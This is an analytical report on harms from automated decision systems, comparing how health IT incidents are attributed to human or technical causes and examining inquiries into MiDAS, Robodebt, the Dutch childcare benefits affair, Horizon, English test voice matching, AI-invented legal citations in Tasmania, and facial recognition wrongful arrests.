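Two studies by Magrabi, Ong and colleagues allow a fairly good comparison. *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* covered reports that health professionals in one Australian state filed voluntarily between 2003 and 2005. It attributed 45% of the problems to the way people interacted with the computer and the rest to the machine. *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology* (2012) then applied much the same classification, with four extra categories for technical problems, to MAUDE reports from 2008 to 2010. It found 712 problems in 436 events, and only 4% of the problems were human. Patients came to harm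 in 46 of the events, and four died.

Human error also accounts for a large share of other reports from health workers. Frontline staff in Pennsylvania had filed 3,099 reports about electronic health records by 2012. Most concerned mistakes in entering data, and only a few involved a technical failure. In the Netherlands, *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013) examined 668 computer-related incidents that pharmacies and hospitals had reported over a year. Of the hospital incidents, 55% concerned people's input when ordering medicines on a computer.

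This pattern makes sense because a nurse can see that a colleague typed the wrong dose but may not know that a software update changed a default setting. Manufacturers hear about machines that break and have a legal duty to report the failures, but they are less likely to hear about a typing mistake that staff corrected on the ward.

Two Swedish studies complicate the explanation. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) examined 37 incidents with health software. Each had a description from the health professional who reported it, and most also had a usable conclusion from the manufacturer. The health professionals' descriptions pointed to a human factor in 8 of 36 incidents (22%). After the manufacturers' investigations, human factors made up 10 of 34 causes (29%).

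The share attributed to human mistakes rose slightly, perhaps because manufacturers have an interest in finding the user at fault. It should have fallen if health workers always tended to notice human mistakes and manufacturers technical ones. This is the only one of these comparisons in which both groups judged the same incidents, although the sample is small.

The first report and the manufacturer's later investigation also disagreed more often than the totals suggest. Of the 32 incidents for which both gave a cause, the manufacturer gave a different one in 15. Eight changed from technical to human, six from human to technical, and one from human to a mixture of both. The overall percentages are similar only because most of these changes cancelled out.

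Jabin, Pan and Nilsson (2024), in *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, found a much larger human share. They collected reports from hospital staff and local databases, and attributed 77 of 120 problems (64%) to human factors. But they considered only problems with patients' details, such as a wrong diagnosis in a record or a missing prescription, and concentrating on information that people type into records raises the share of human error. They attributed 52 of the 58 problems with wrong or missing information to human factors, compared with 25 of the 62 problems with documents, such as a lost record or an outdated prescription.

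| Incidents | Source of the account | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| US reports on health software, 2008–2010 (Magrabi and colleagues) | Reports to the regulator | 4% of problems |
| US reports on machine-learning devices, 2015–2021 | Mostly manufacturers | 7% of events |
| Swedish software incidents, first report (Jabin and colleagues) | Health professionals | 22% of causes |
| The same Swedish incidents, after investigation | Manufacturers | 29% of causes |
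| Australian computer incidents, 2003–2005 (Magrabi and colleagues) | Health professionals | 45% of problems |
| Dutch hospital medication incidents, 2010–2011 | Hospitals | 55% of incidents |
| Swedish problems with patients' details, 2016–2021 (Jabin and colleagues) | Mostly hospital databases | 64% of problems |

Who reported the incidents explains part of the spread in the table. The lowest figures come from a regulator's database and the highest from hospitals, but figures from health professionals' reports alone range from 22% to 45%. The criteria for including incidents in each collection seem to matter at least as much. The 22% figure comes from Swedish incidents that had all gone to manufacturers for investigation as suspected product problems, so they will include relatively few plain human mistakes. The percentages also measure slightly different things, since some count incidents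 and others count problems, and one incident can involve several problems.

*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* points out that classification systems shape which safety problems people recognise. In the Dutch reports, for example, 41% of the computer-related incidents in community pharmacies involved choosing the wrong medicine, and most of these were associated with similar drug names and poorly designed screens. A coder could record the same wrong click as the pharmacist's error or as a fault in the screen's design. A hospital manager reading the first version might order more training, while a reader of the second might ask the supplier to change the drug list.

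### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls avoid some of these difficulties, because each is a formal decision that something needs correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They then checked what kinds of problem manufacturers, clinicians and others had reported for each device in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in Europe.

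Usage problems were the most common type among the 43 recalled devices. They were reported for 12 devices, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for output problems. In a statistical model that adjusted for other characteristics, devices with reported usage problems had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall of devices without them. The range of plausible values was 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are just compatible with no difference.

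The difference between 12, 11 and 10 recalled devices is tiny, and the same device can appear in all three groups. The recall rates are also almost identical for devices with usage problems (12 of 31, or about 39%) and those with output problems (10 of 26, or about 38%). Ren and colleagues write that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but their codes record only that someone had reported such a problem for the device at some point, not that the problem led to the recall. Some of the safety notices may have been part of the recall itself.

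An earlier study of the causes of the recalls, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, got a different result. MedTech Dive reported that the study covered 950 devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by the delay or loss of a function. On that evidence, incorrect outputs lead to more recalls than incorrect use. This is to be expected, because recalls are meant to address faulty products rather than mistakes by hurried clinicians.

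Both studies also point to a lack of clinical testing as an earlier cause. Dai said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Ren and colleagues found that 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study were recalled (7.8%), compared with 13 of the 505 with such a study (2.6%). Clinical testing can reveal both bad algorithms and screens that people misunderstand, and when a company skips it, hospitals are left to discover these problems.

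### What the counts leave out

Every collection described here depends on somebody deciding to report, and nobody knows how reporting rates differ between technical faults and operator errors. Suppose each caused 1,000 incidents, and people reported 10% of the faults but only 1% of the operator errors. The database would contain 100 faults and 10 operator errors, and technical faults would seem to have caused 91% of the incidents. In the FDA's 266 events, device problems outnumber use problems by almost fourteen to one. If device problems were fourteen times as likely as use problems to be reported, the true numbers would be about equal.

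A difference that large is plausible, since operators who report their own mistakes may face discipline, while a manufacturer that hides a malfunction may be breaking the law. But it is a guess, and the bias could be smaller, or could run in the other direction in a hospital's own reporting system.

News coverage is also biased. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents incidents that grab attention or touch on current debates, and that integration harm is probably under-represented. A wrong benefit decision that a caseworker approves during routine work neither grabs attention nor touches on a current debate. The people who submit reports are also an unusual group. Richards and colleagues found that a handful had each submitted hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

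The counts also lack a denominator, the number of times people used each system. The mammography machine's 184 events could mean that it was unreliable, that hospitals used it heavily or that its manufacturer was conscientious about reporting. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many scans it performed. Similarly, the eleven wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate of error if police had run a thousand searches than if they had run a million.

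Incident reports also cannot show what share of wrong outputs operators catch, because successful corrections seldom lead to a report. Users intercepted a potentially harmful problem in 11 of the 266 FDA events (4%), for example by recognising that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high. This percentage should not be read as the rate at which users catch such problems.

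## Official inquiries into mass wrong decisions

Public inquiries, auditors and courts can demand documents and question witnesses, so they can often find out what staff knew about a faulty system and who had warned their managers. News stories and incident reports seldom include this information. Official investigations have examined some of the largest known harms from automated decision systems, including false accusations of fraud, debts that people did not owe and wrongful convictions. Human review in these cases ranged from none to two people checking every flag.

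### Fraud findings that nobody reviewed

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports and flagged mismatches. Michigan Public (2015) quoted Gray, a critic of the system, as saying that MiDAS then issued a fraud determination "very quickly and without any human intervention".

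Northern Express (2025) described a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. The employer had reported her actual pay for each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name. Comparing pay records can reveal a discrepancy, but it cannot establish the intention to deceive that fraud requires.

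MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people through these fully automated findings. If those people are the 93%, the review covered roughly 21,500 fully automated findings. The 93% rate does not apply to all 53,633 cases, because about 28,000 further findings that involved a person had a lower but still significant error rate.

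The gap between the two groups may partly reflect what human review achieved, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and staff may have received different kinds of case. MiDAS also went through old claims from as far back as 2007. A consultants' report from September 2014 noted that work on these older cases was more complicated, partly because the agency had converted the data from a previous system.

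No operator could have prevented the fully automated accusations, because the agency had assigned no one to check them. Bridge Michigan described MiDAS as designed to run without human oversight. The agency was under financial pressure when it chose full automation. According to the Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's school of public policy, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession in which the state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3%. Michigan's fraud penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so accusations could bring in money, although this does not prove that managers wanted false ones.

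The agency had a warning in its own figures, having established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The increase could have meant either that the new software was making mistakes or that it was finding fraud the old system had missed. If someone had picked 20 of the automated findings at random and phoned the claimants and employers, they would probably have found that 18 or 19 were wrong.

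The state's Auditor General reported in 2016 that only 8% of the fraud findings had survived an appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016), and that many of the accused had never received a notice. By then the agency had already stopped issuing findings without human involvement, having done so two weeks after Michigan Public broadcast the complaints about "robo-fraud". That was quick compared with the other cases, but claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

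### Averaged incomes

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year, and compared that with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. The government treated the result of this averaging as evidence of debt, whereas Martin had averaged her own pay and the computer treated the result as fraud.

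Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses their job and claims benefits from January to June, reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits. The resulting debt is false, even though the tax record and the person's reports are correct and the software calculated correctly.

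The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

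The averaging rule was an unusual technical fault, because testing the code would not have revealed it. Anyone who understood how casual workers are paid could have predicted the errors from a one-line description of the method. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

Caseworkers could have asked for payslips before raising a debt, but the performance targets that EDPS described gave them little reason to. Senior officials, departmental lawyers and ministers were better placed to stop the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, notes that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several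 oversight agencies had held inquiries and that a tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous cases.

Those tribunal decisions corrected individual debts, but the department kept using the rule that had produced the debts. Even if a claimant won an appeal, the next person with the same pattern of work would still get a notice.

Holmes attributed the harm mainly to people in government rather than to software, and her findings are hard to describe as misplaced trust in a machine. She found that the scheme was rushed in with little interest in whether it was legal, and that public servants went to great lengths to please ministers on "a quest for savings". She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

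Robodebt lasted about 52 months, about 35 of them after the end of 2016. If the department had heeded the warnings and stopped then, it would have avoided around two-thirds of the debts, assuming it raised them at a steady rate. The true share is probably higher, since the scheme began as a pilot and grew in later budgets.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used software to choose whom to investigate, but much of the harm came afterwards, from people's decisions and from the law. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, examined how the authority had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many fell deep into debt.

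The Dutch tax authority's process for benefit applications included a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law and discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the civil servants who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. They could look for problems in a parent's file, but they could not tell whether there was a good reason for its high score.

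A high risk score ruined parents only in combination with the authority's harsh practices. The authority applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for a whole year. It also investigated groups of parents together because they had used the same childcare agency. These practices would still have harmed many families without the risk model. With a milder repayment rule, a wrongly flagged parent might have had to do little more than spend an afternoon finding receipts. The affair is therefore weaker evidence about automated systems than people often assume, although the model did help to decide who faced the harsh treatment.

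In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families, and a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The authority continued its approach despite these warnings, partly because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

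### False shortfalls at the Post Office

In 1999, the UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs sometimes made it show losses that had not happened. People using the system recognised almost at once that something was wrong, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls as real. It demanded the money from postmasters, who run branches under contract, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

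The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was introduced that it could produce false data. Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system was in use, and members of parliament later took up their complaints. The Post Office continued to prosecute people in England and Wales based on Horizon data until the autumn of 2013, so nearly all of these prosecutions came after the first warnings.

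Postmasters used Horizon every day but had no authority to correct a shortfall. For the purposes of oversight, its operators were the investigators and prosecutors who had to decide whether a figure from Horizon proved a crime. English law made their position easier, because courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The postmasters fit Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone well, because they took the blame for a fault they could neither see nor repair.

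Williams considers it almost impossible to establish exactly how many people suffered. He counted about 10,000 eligible claimants in the compensation schemes and expected hundreds more. Some had lost tens of pounds, and others had gone to prison or become bankrupt. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of wrongful convictions at around 1,000, and reports the inquiry's finding of a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what had happened to them. The Post Office's response to the inquiry, *We apologise unreservedly*, states that over £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid to 9,100 people by then.

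Williams attributed the harm to both the defective data and "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions. He has not yet published his detailed account of who knew what. The 2025 volume concentrated on the victims and their compensation, and in July Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes would take some months more. Before he publishes, he has to warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. It is already clear that people at both organisations knew about false shortfalls, but not which of them made the decisions that kept the prosecutions going.

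The fault may persist. Branches were still using a version of Horizon from 2017 when Williams reported. He had assumed it was far more robust than earlier versions, but after hearing from Fujitsu and postmasters he wrote that this assumption might no longer be wholly justified.

### Voice matches in English tests

The English-test case involved much more human checking than any of these cases. Many applicants for UK visas had to pass a test run by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. In February 2014 a BBC documentary showed stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions. ETS then used voice recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under several names.

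According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 recordings from the UK and overseas, or 88%. People often misreport this figure as 97%. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged recording independently. They confirmed 33,735 matches (58%) and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729 (42%). After that, ETS looked at the pattern of results in each test centre and changed some classifications.

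After the whole process, ETS had classed 97% of the tests taken in the UK as invalid or questionable. It declared 33,663 invalid (58%) and 22,476 questionable (39%), and cleared 2,222. A test could be classed as questionable because many others at the same centre were invalid, even if the evidence about that candidate was weak.

Hoffmann classed this case as a failure of human oversight, but the listeners declined to confirm more than two-fifths of what the software gave them, far more than the phrase "rubber stamp" suggests. Their doubts often helped the candidate only a little. The Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration, let people with questionable results keep their existing visas, but required them to take another test and attend an interview to extend those visas.

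If cheating was common, many confirmations would be expected anyway, and there is strong evidence that it was. About 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, whereas only 28% of the candidates ETS cleared showed fluency. By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people involved in organising the fraud. The audit office thought it reasonable to conclude that cheating had happened on a large scale, but it could not tell how many innocent people the checks had also caught.

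Two experts tried to estimate the error rate. One, commissioned by the National Union of Students in 2015, suggested that the software might have been wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert concluded in 2016 that fewer than 1% of the people with invalid results were innocent. He started from the 2% error rate in an earlier trial on a different ETS test, and reasoned that the listeners must have reduced it by rejecting 42% of the matches.

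That last step requires an assumption about which matches the listeners rejected. Suppose 2% of the 58,464 flags were false, or about 1,170. If the listeners had rejected 42% of matches at random, about 2% of the confirmed ones would still have been false. To bring the rate below 1%, they would have had to reject more than 70% of the false matches. They may have done so, because they had strict criteria and could hear features of speech that the software did not use. But neither expert knew how accurate the listeners were, and ETS had not run a pilot or control group on this test that could have measured their accuracy.

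A second listener helps less if both listeners make the same mistakes. If each accepted 30% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, they would both accept only 9% of false matches. If poor recordings or similar accents fooled them both, the figure could be close to 30%. Both were also judging a match the software had already proposed, rather than starting from a neutral question about whose voice it was.

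The Home Office relied on ETS's listeners and revoked visas for two years without expert assurance that the method worked. Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in voice recognition. A court later criticised the department's witnesses for lacking this expertise, but found the evidence as a whole just sufficient to require candidates to answer the accusation, partly because unusual patterns of marks supported it.

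The marks also contained signs of error that the Home Office did not pursue. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the score was below the level required for study, though a professional stand-in would be unlikely to score so low. The audit office found no evidence that the department had looked for innocent people among the accused. One student's bank records placed him in London on the day the Home Office said he had taken his test in Leicester. He was told that this did not help him, because a stand-in could have taken the test.

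By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the tests had left the UK, including about 2,500 whom the government had removed by force. Some had cheated, and some may have left for other reasons. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that the person had proved their innocence in 17% of them. That is about 65 people, but the total number falsely accused could be much higher because many people never had an appeal.

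### Invented cases in Tasmania

A smaller case from 2026 involved a wrong output that anyone with access to a legal database could have checked. The Parole Board of Tasmania had barred Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole after serving 13 years for murder, from claiming in the media that she was innocent. Pulse Tasmania reported that the board imposed the condition in December 2024 and replaced it with a broader one in May 2025. The board had justified the restriction with a document that its secretary prepared using AI.

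The Human Rights Law Centre, which brought the challenge, described the document's legal authorities as "likely AI-generated hallucinations", according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). In September 2026 the state conceded that both conditions were invalid, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared them invalid. For almost two years, Neill-Fraser could not publicly dispute her conviction, which still stands, without risking a return to prison.

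The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) described the order as based on fake AI information. *AI injustice* (Banks, 2026) lists the court's broader reasons as procedural fairness, legal unreasonableness and uncertainty. The board might have imposed the same condition without the invented cases, in which case the AI tool caused little or none of the harm. But someone who looked for the cases and failed to find them might have asked whether the board had the power to restrict her speech at all.

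The secretary and the board members were clearly operators, and looking up the cases would have taken minutes. It is less clear what rules the board had for using AI, or whether this was the only time. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reported in October that an independent review would cover any unreliable AI-generated material in the board's work.

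### Are managers who ignore warnings operators?

All of these cases involved an actual or suspected technical fault, and all but the fully automated findings in Michigan also involved failures by people who handled the outputs. The cases differed more in the choices the deployers made.

| Case | Technical fault | Operator error | Deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, fully automated findings | A rule treated mismatched records as fraud | None, as nobody reviewed the findings | Let the software accuse people by itself |
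| Robodebt | Averaging produced false debts | Staff sent notices without proper review | Chose averaging, set targets and continued despite warnings |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The risk model used nationality | Staff pursued parents without good evidence of fraud | Demanded full repayment over small errors and gave staff no reasons for scores |
| Horizon | Bugs created false shortfalls | Investigators and prosecutors treated the figures as proof | Insisted that the data were reliable |
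| English tests | An unknown number of false voice matches | Listeners confirmed an unknown number of them | Revoked visas for two years without expert assurance |
| Tasmanian Parole Board | An AI tool invented legal authorities | The secretary and the board relied on them | Rules on the use of AI are unclear |

Managers who ignored warnings could go in either of the last two columns. They could reasonably be called operators, because they were people who knew or should have known that outputs could be wrong and let them stand. On that view, a Post Office executive who dismissed years of complaints was over-relying on Horizon just as much as an investigator who accepted one false shortfall.

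Most of these warnings concerned the whole system rather than the particular cases that operators deal with. An official who learns that averaging produces false debts and keeps the scheme running has made a decision about every future case, which is the deployer's role. The same official acts as an operator when deciding whether to withdraw one claimant's debt. Some managers made both kinds of decision, so the test has to apply to the decision rather than the job title.

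Whether operator error or technical faults cause more harm can depend on whether managers count as operators. If they do, operator error contributed to nearly every wrong decision in the table. If they don't, it contributed to none of the roughly 20,000 false accusations that Michigan's agency made automatically, and to an uncertain share of the others.

If the caseworkers, investigators and listeners had all done excellent work but their managers had acted no differently, the people whom MiDAS accused automatically would not have been helped. The harm from Robodebt would have been reduced, though staff who stopped to collect payslips would have missed their targets and might have lost their jobs or been given new instructions. Careful prosecutors could have prevented many of the Horizon convictions, but the Post Office could still have demanded money under its contracts.

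If front-line staff had behaved as they did but managers had paused each system at the first credible warning, Australia would have avoided at least about two-thirds of its false debts, and the Post Office would have avoided nearly all of its prosecutions. How many wrong findings Michigan would have avoided depends on whether the jump in fraud cases during 2014 counts as a credible warning. On this evidence, managers' decisions accounted for more of the wrong decisions than front-line mistakes did in the Robodebt and Horizon cases and in Michigan's automated findings. The same comparison can't be made for the English tests because nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent.

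Some managers may have sincerely believed that their systems were reliable, which would be automation bias at a higher level. Others apparently knew better, and excessive trust in software cannot explain the dishonesty that Holmes found. Training people to question outputs might help the first group, but it would not stop an official who already knows that the outputs are wrong and wants the savings anyway.

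### What inquiries cannot show

Governments set up inquiries after a fault has got past every safeguard and harmed many people, so investigators nearly always find that somebody ignored a warning. Suppose 100 agencies discover serious faults in their software, and 95 fix them within weeks while five carry on until there is a scandal. Inquiries into those five would find negligent managers every time, although managers had acted properly in 95% of cases. Like incident reports, inquiries also miss cases where front-line staff caught an error.

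Official inquiries are much better at explaining how a harm happened than at estimating how often such harms occur. They can establish that a fault existed and that a named official received a memo about it and did nothing, but not how many similar memos led to a repair.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge these cases fairly. We now know the postmasters were right, but an organisation that accuses people of dishonesty also receives denials from people who are guilty. The Home Office could not have cleared everyone who protested, since many of them probably had cheated. A fair judgement of its officials depends more on what checks they made, such as whether they investigated the low scores among supposed experts, than on how many complaints they received.

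The depth of the evidence varies too. The Robodebt commission held 303 hours of hearings and heard 115 witnesses, whereas the UK audit office had to rely on the Home Office's records and could not test ETS's classifications itself. Williams is also legally barred from deciding whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable, so even his remaining volumes will not settle how much blame each person bears.

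## Police action after false matches and alerts

Official inquiries deal with thousands of wrong decisions at once, but a false face match usually harms one person. The lawsuit that follows can show in some detail what each officer did with the software's output.

### How a search leads to an arrest

Police start with a probe image, such as a frame from a bank's security camera. Facial recognition software compares it with a database of photographs, often police mugshots, and returns the most similar faces in ranked order. A person picks one of these candidates or rejects them all. An investigator should treat any match as a lead and look for independent evidence before asking for an arrest warrant.

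Technical faults occur in the first half of this process. The probe image may be too poor to compare, or the algorithm may rank an innocent person above the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, and even a list of ten that includes the culprit has nine innocent people on it. The reviewer and the investigator can each stop the error after that.

Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has represented several of the people arrested, point out that the software is designed to find similar faces. A lookalike at the top of the list is therefore not always a malfunction. The match may be correct as a finding that two faces look similar, even though it is wrong as an identification of the culprit. Much of the argument over who is to blame depends on which of these the output is taken to mean.

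### Fifteen known arrests

By about April 2026, Yu and Wessler had listed fourteen people whom US police wrongfully arrested after false matches. The list has one or two arrests for each year from 2019 to 2024 and three for 2025: Trevis Williams in New York, Angela Lipps in Tennessee and Beau Burgess in Orlando. It leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose 2024 arrest over a fraudulent cheque brings the total to at least fifteen. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

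Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, and Hoffmann, who coded such arrests as AI failures, counted at least eleven. The fifteen include no arrests from 2026, but cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and she became the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list almost five years later. It is too early to say whether such arrests are becoming more common.

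### The checks that police skipped

In most of the well-documented cases, an ordinary check would have raised serious doubts about the match:

| Person and year of arrest | Check skipped or discounted | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Forensic results | DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Physical description | He had tattoos all down his arms |
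| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Alibi | Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, not Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Physical description | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Alibi | He lived more than 300 miles from the crime |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, 2024 | Alibi | He was not at the bank |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | Physical description | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

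Most of these details come from the ACLU or from the people suing, and courts have not yet tested all of them, though a person's height or pregnancy is hard to dispute.

Kimberlee Williams's case also shows how people passing on a match can leave out the warning that it came from face recognition software. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

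Detectives in those two counties had not been told about the software match, so they could hardly discount it, but they could have asked who had recognised her. None of them tried to find out whether she had been in Maryland, and nobody followed up another name on a fraudulent cheque. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. According to Yu and Wessler, police also hid their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant, so the judge could not question it either. Williams spent six months in jail.

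### How a line-up repeats the error

Police often look for a witness. They place the matched person's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people who are not suspects, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. Yu and Wessler write that such line-ups led to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

Facial recognition software selects a suspect from a large database because that person looks like the culprit, while the fillers in a lineup usually look less like the culprit. An honest witness may therefore choose the suspect because of the same resemblance.

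Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect from a mistaken tip 10% of the time. The witness is then eight times as likely to pick the suspect if the suspect is guilty. If software instead supplies an innocent suspect who closely resembles the culprit, and witnesses pick that lookalike 60% of the time, they are only 1.3 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. Suppose also that half of all suspects are guilty before any line-up. If two witnesses independently pick the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to about 98% for a suspect from a tip, but only to 64% for a suspect from the software.

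Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the ACLU says the police ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software and obtained a warrant for Dillon's arrest using only the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up. Dillon says he has never been to the town, and licence-plate scans found no trace of his car near the scene.

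The police deny that they relied on face recognition alone, since two witnesses also picked Dillon out, Biometric Update reported. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone offered him a match alone as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. But the witnesses were shown Dillon because of the match, and he looked like the suspect, so their identifications add little evidence. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom they wrongfully arrested in 2020, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law.

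### What The Washington Post found

In January 2025 The Washington Post published an investigation of police use of face recognition. One of its main cases was Christopher Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested over a brutal assault. A surgical mask had partly hidden the face in the image used for the search. Under the city's policy, results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. An investigator still built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent ties to the crime scene. He spent 17 months in jail and needed more than two years to clear his name.

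The Post examined eight known wrongful arrests and concluded that some officers appeared to "treat software suggestions as facts" (Fortune, 2025). Officers failed to check alibis and ignored obvious physical differences. According to the newspaper's summary of *Arrested by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, police also routinely broke local rules on the technology and did little or no follow-up investigation.

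Eight cases are too few to establish that this was routine. The Post also relied on public records and dozens of interviews. According to Biometric Update, it had obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states for a 2024 article. This evidence is much broader, although departments that hand over their records may not be typical.

Seven of the eight people were Black. Police carelessness alone would explain this only if officers were more careless with Black suspects or searched for them more often. The software and its databases are another possible explanation. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have found that most algorithms misidentify people with darker skin more often, according to Biometric Update. Fortune also cites a 2020 ACLU study, which found that Black people are more likely to be in mugshot databases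 because police arrest them more often for minor crimes. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In a case from Maryland, the human check worked and armed police came anyway. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects resembling guns. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends, eating crisps after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

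- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** Two senior school safety staff and a safety official from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

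Officers drew their guns, and handcuffed and searched Allen. Four students are now suing and say that police treated all of them this way.

Omnilert's staff had already reviewed and forwarded the alert, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alert resulted from the position and movement of Allen's hand and the reflective object in it, not from the bag alone.

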